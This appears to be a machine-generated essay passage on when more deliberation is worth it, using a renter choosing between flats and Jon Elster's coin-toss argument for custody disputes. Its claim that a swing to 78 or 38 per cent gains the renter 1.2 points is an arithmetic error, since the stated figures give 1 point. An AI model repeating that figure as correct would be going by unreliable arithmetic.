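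Suppose the renter is 58 per cent sure that the side-street flat is better than the main-road one, and that the better flat is worth 10 points more to her. If another evening of thought would move her to either 63 or 53 per cent, she would choose the side street in both cases, so the evening would gain her nothing. If it would move her to either 78 or 38 per cent, it would change her choice half the time and gain her 1.2 points on average. She can judge which is more likely from how far her opinion moved on previous evenings.

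This is a rough way of estimating the value of a computation, and it assumes that the renter's opinion changes for good reasons. To estimate the value of more thought, jimrandomh takes the chance of changing from a wrong answer to a right one, subtracts the chance of the reverse, and multiplies the result by what is at stake. If the renter would switch from wrong to right 16 per cent of the time and from right to wrong 14 per cent, she would change her mind often but gain only 2 per cent of what is at stake. If her opinion has swung back and forth for a week without the swings getting smaller, she may as well stop deliberating.

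A stable opinion can also be wrong. If she keeps repeating the same thoughts, her random errors will eventually average out, but she will still overlook the noise. Before she treats a stable view as a reason to stop, she should ask whether it has held up against any new kind of evidence. A night on the main road might change her view more than another week of thinking.

The third rule applies when the criterion can't rank the options. In *Solomonic Judgements* (1989), the social theorist Jon Elster discusses custody disputes between two fit parents. A court is supposed to choose whichever parent would be better for the child, but often nobody can predict that. The inquiry may drag on while the child suffers from the uncertainty and the parents' conflict. Suppose the inquiry raises the chance of picking the better parent from 50 to 60 per cent, and the better parent is worth 10 units more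 to the child. The child gains 1 unit on average from the inquiry, so if it also does 2 units of harm, an immediate decision would have been better. Elster argues that tossing a coin may then be rational, and that it is irrational to insist on a reasoned answer when reason can't supply one.

If the judge already leans slightly towards one parent, following that hunch is no slower than tossing a coin and may be a little more accurate. But in court, a coin also gives both parents an equal chance and no reason to collect evidence against each other. Fairness doesn't matter when choosing between flats, so the renter could just as well take the one she read about first.

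Elster's rule assumes that she can tell when further inquiry won't help. If two flats score four points each, she may have no reason to prefer either, or she may have one that her score is too coarse to show. She should compare their floor areas before tossing a coin.
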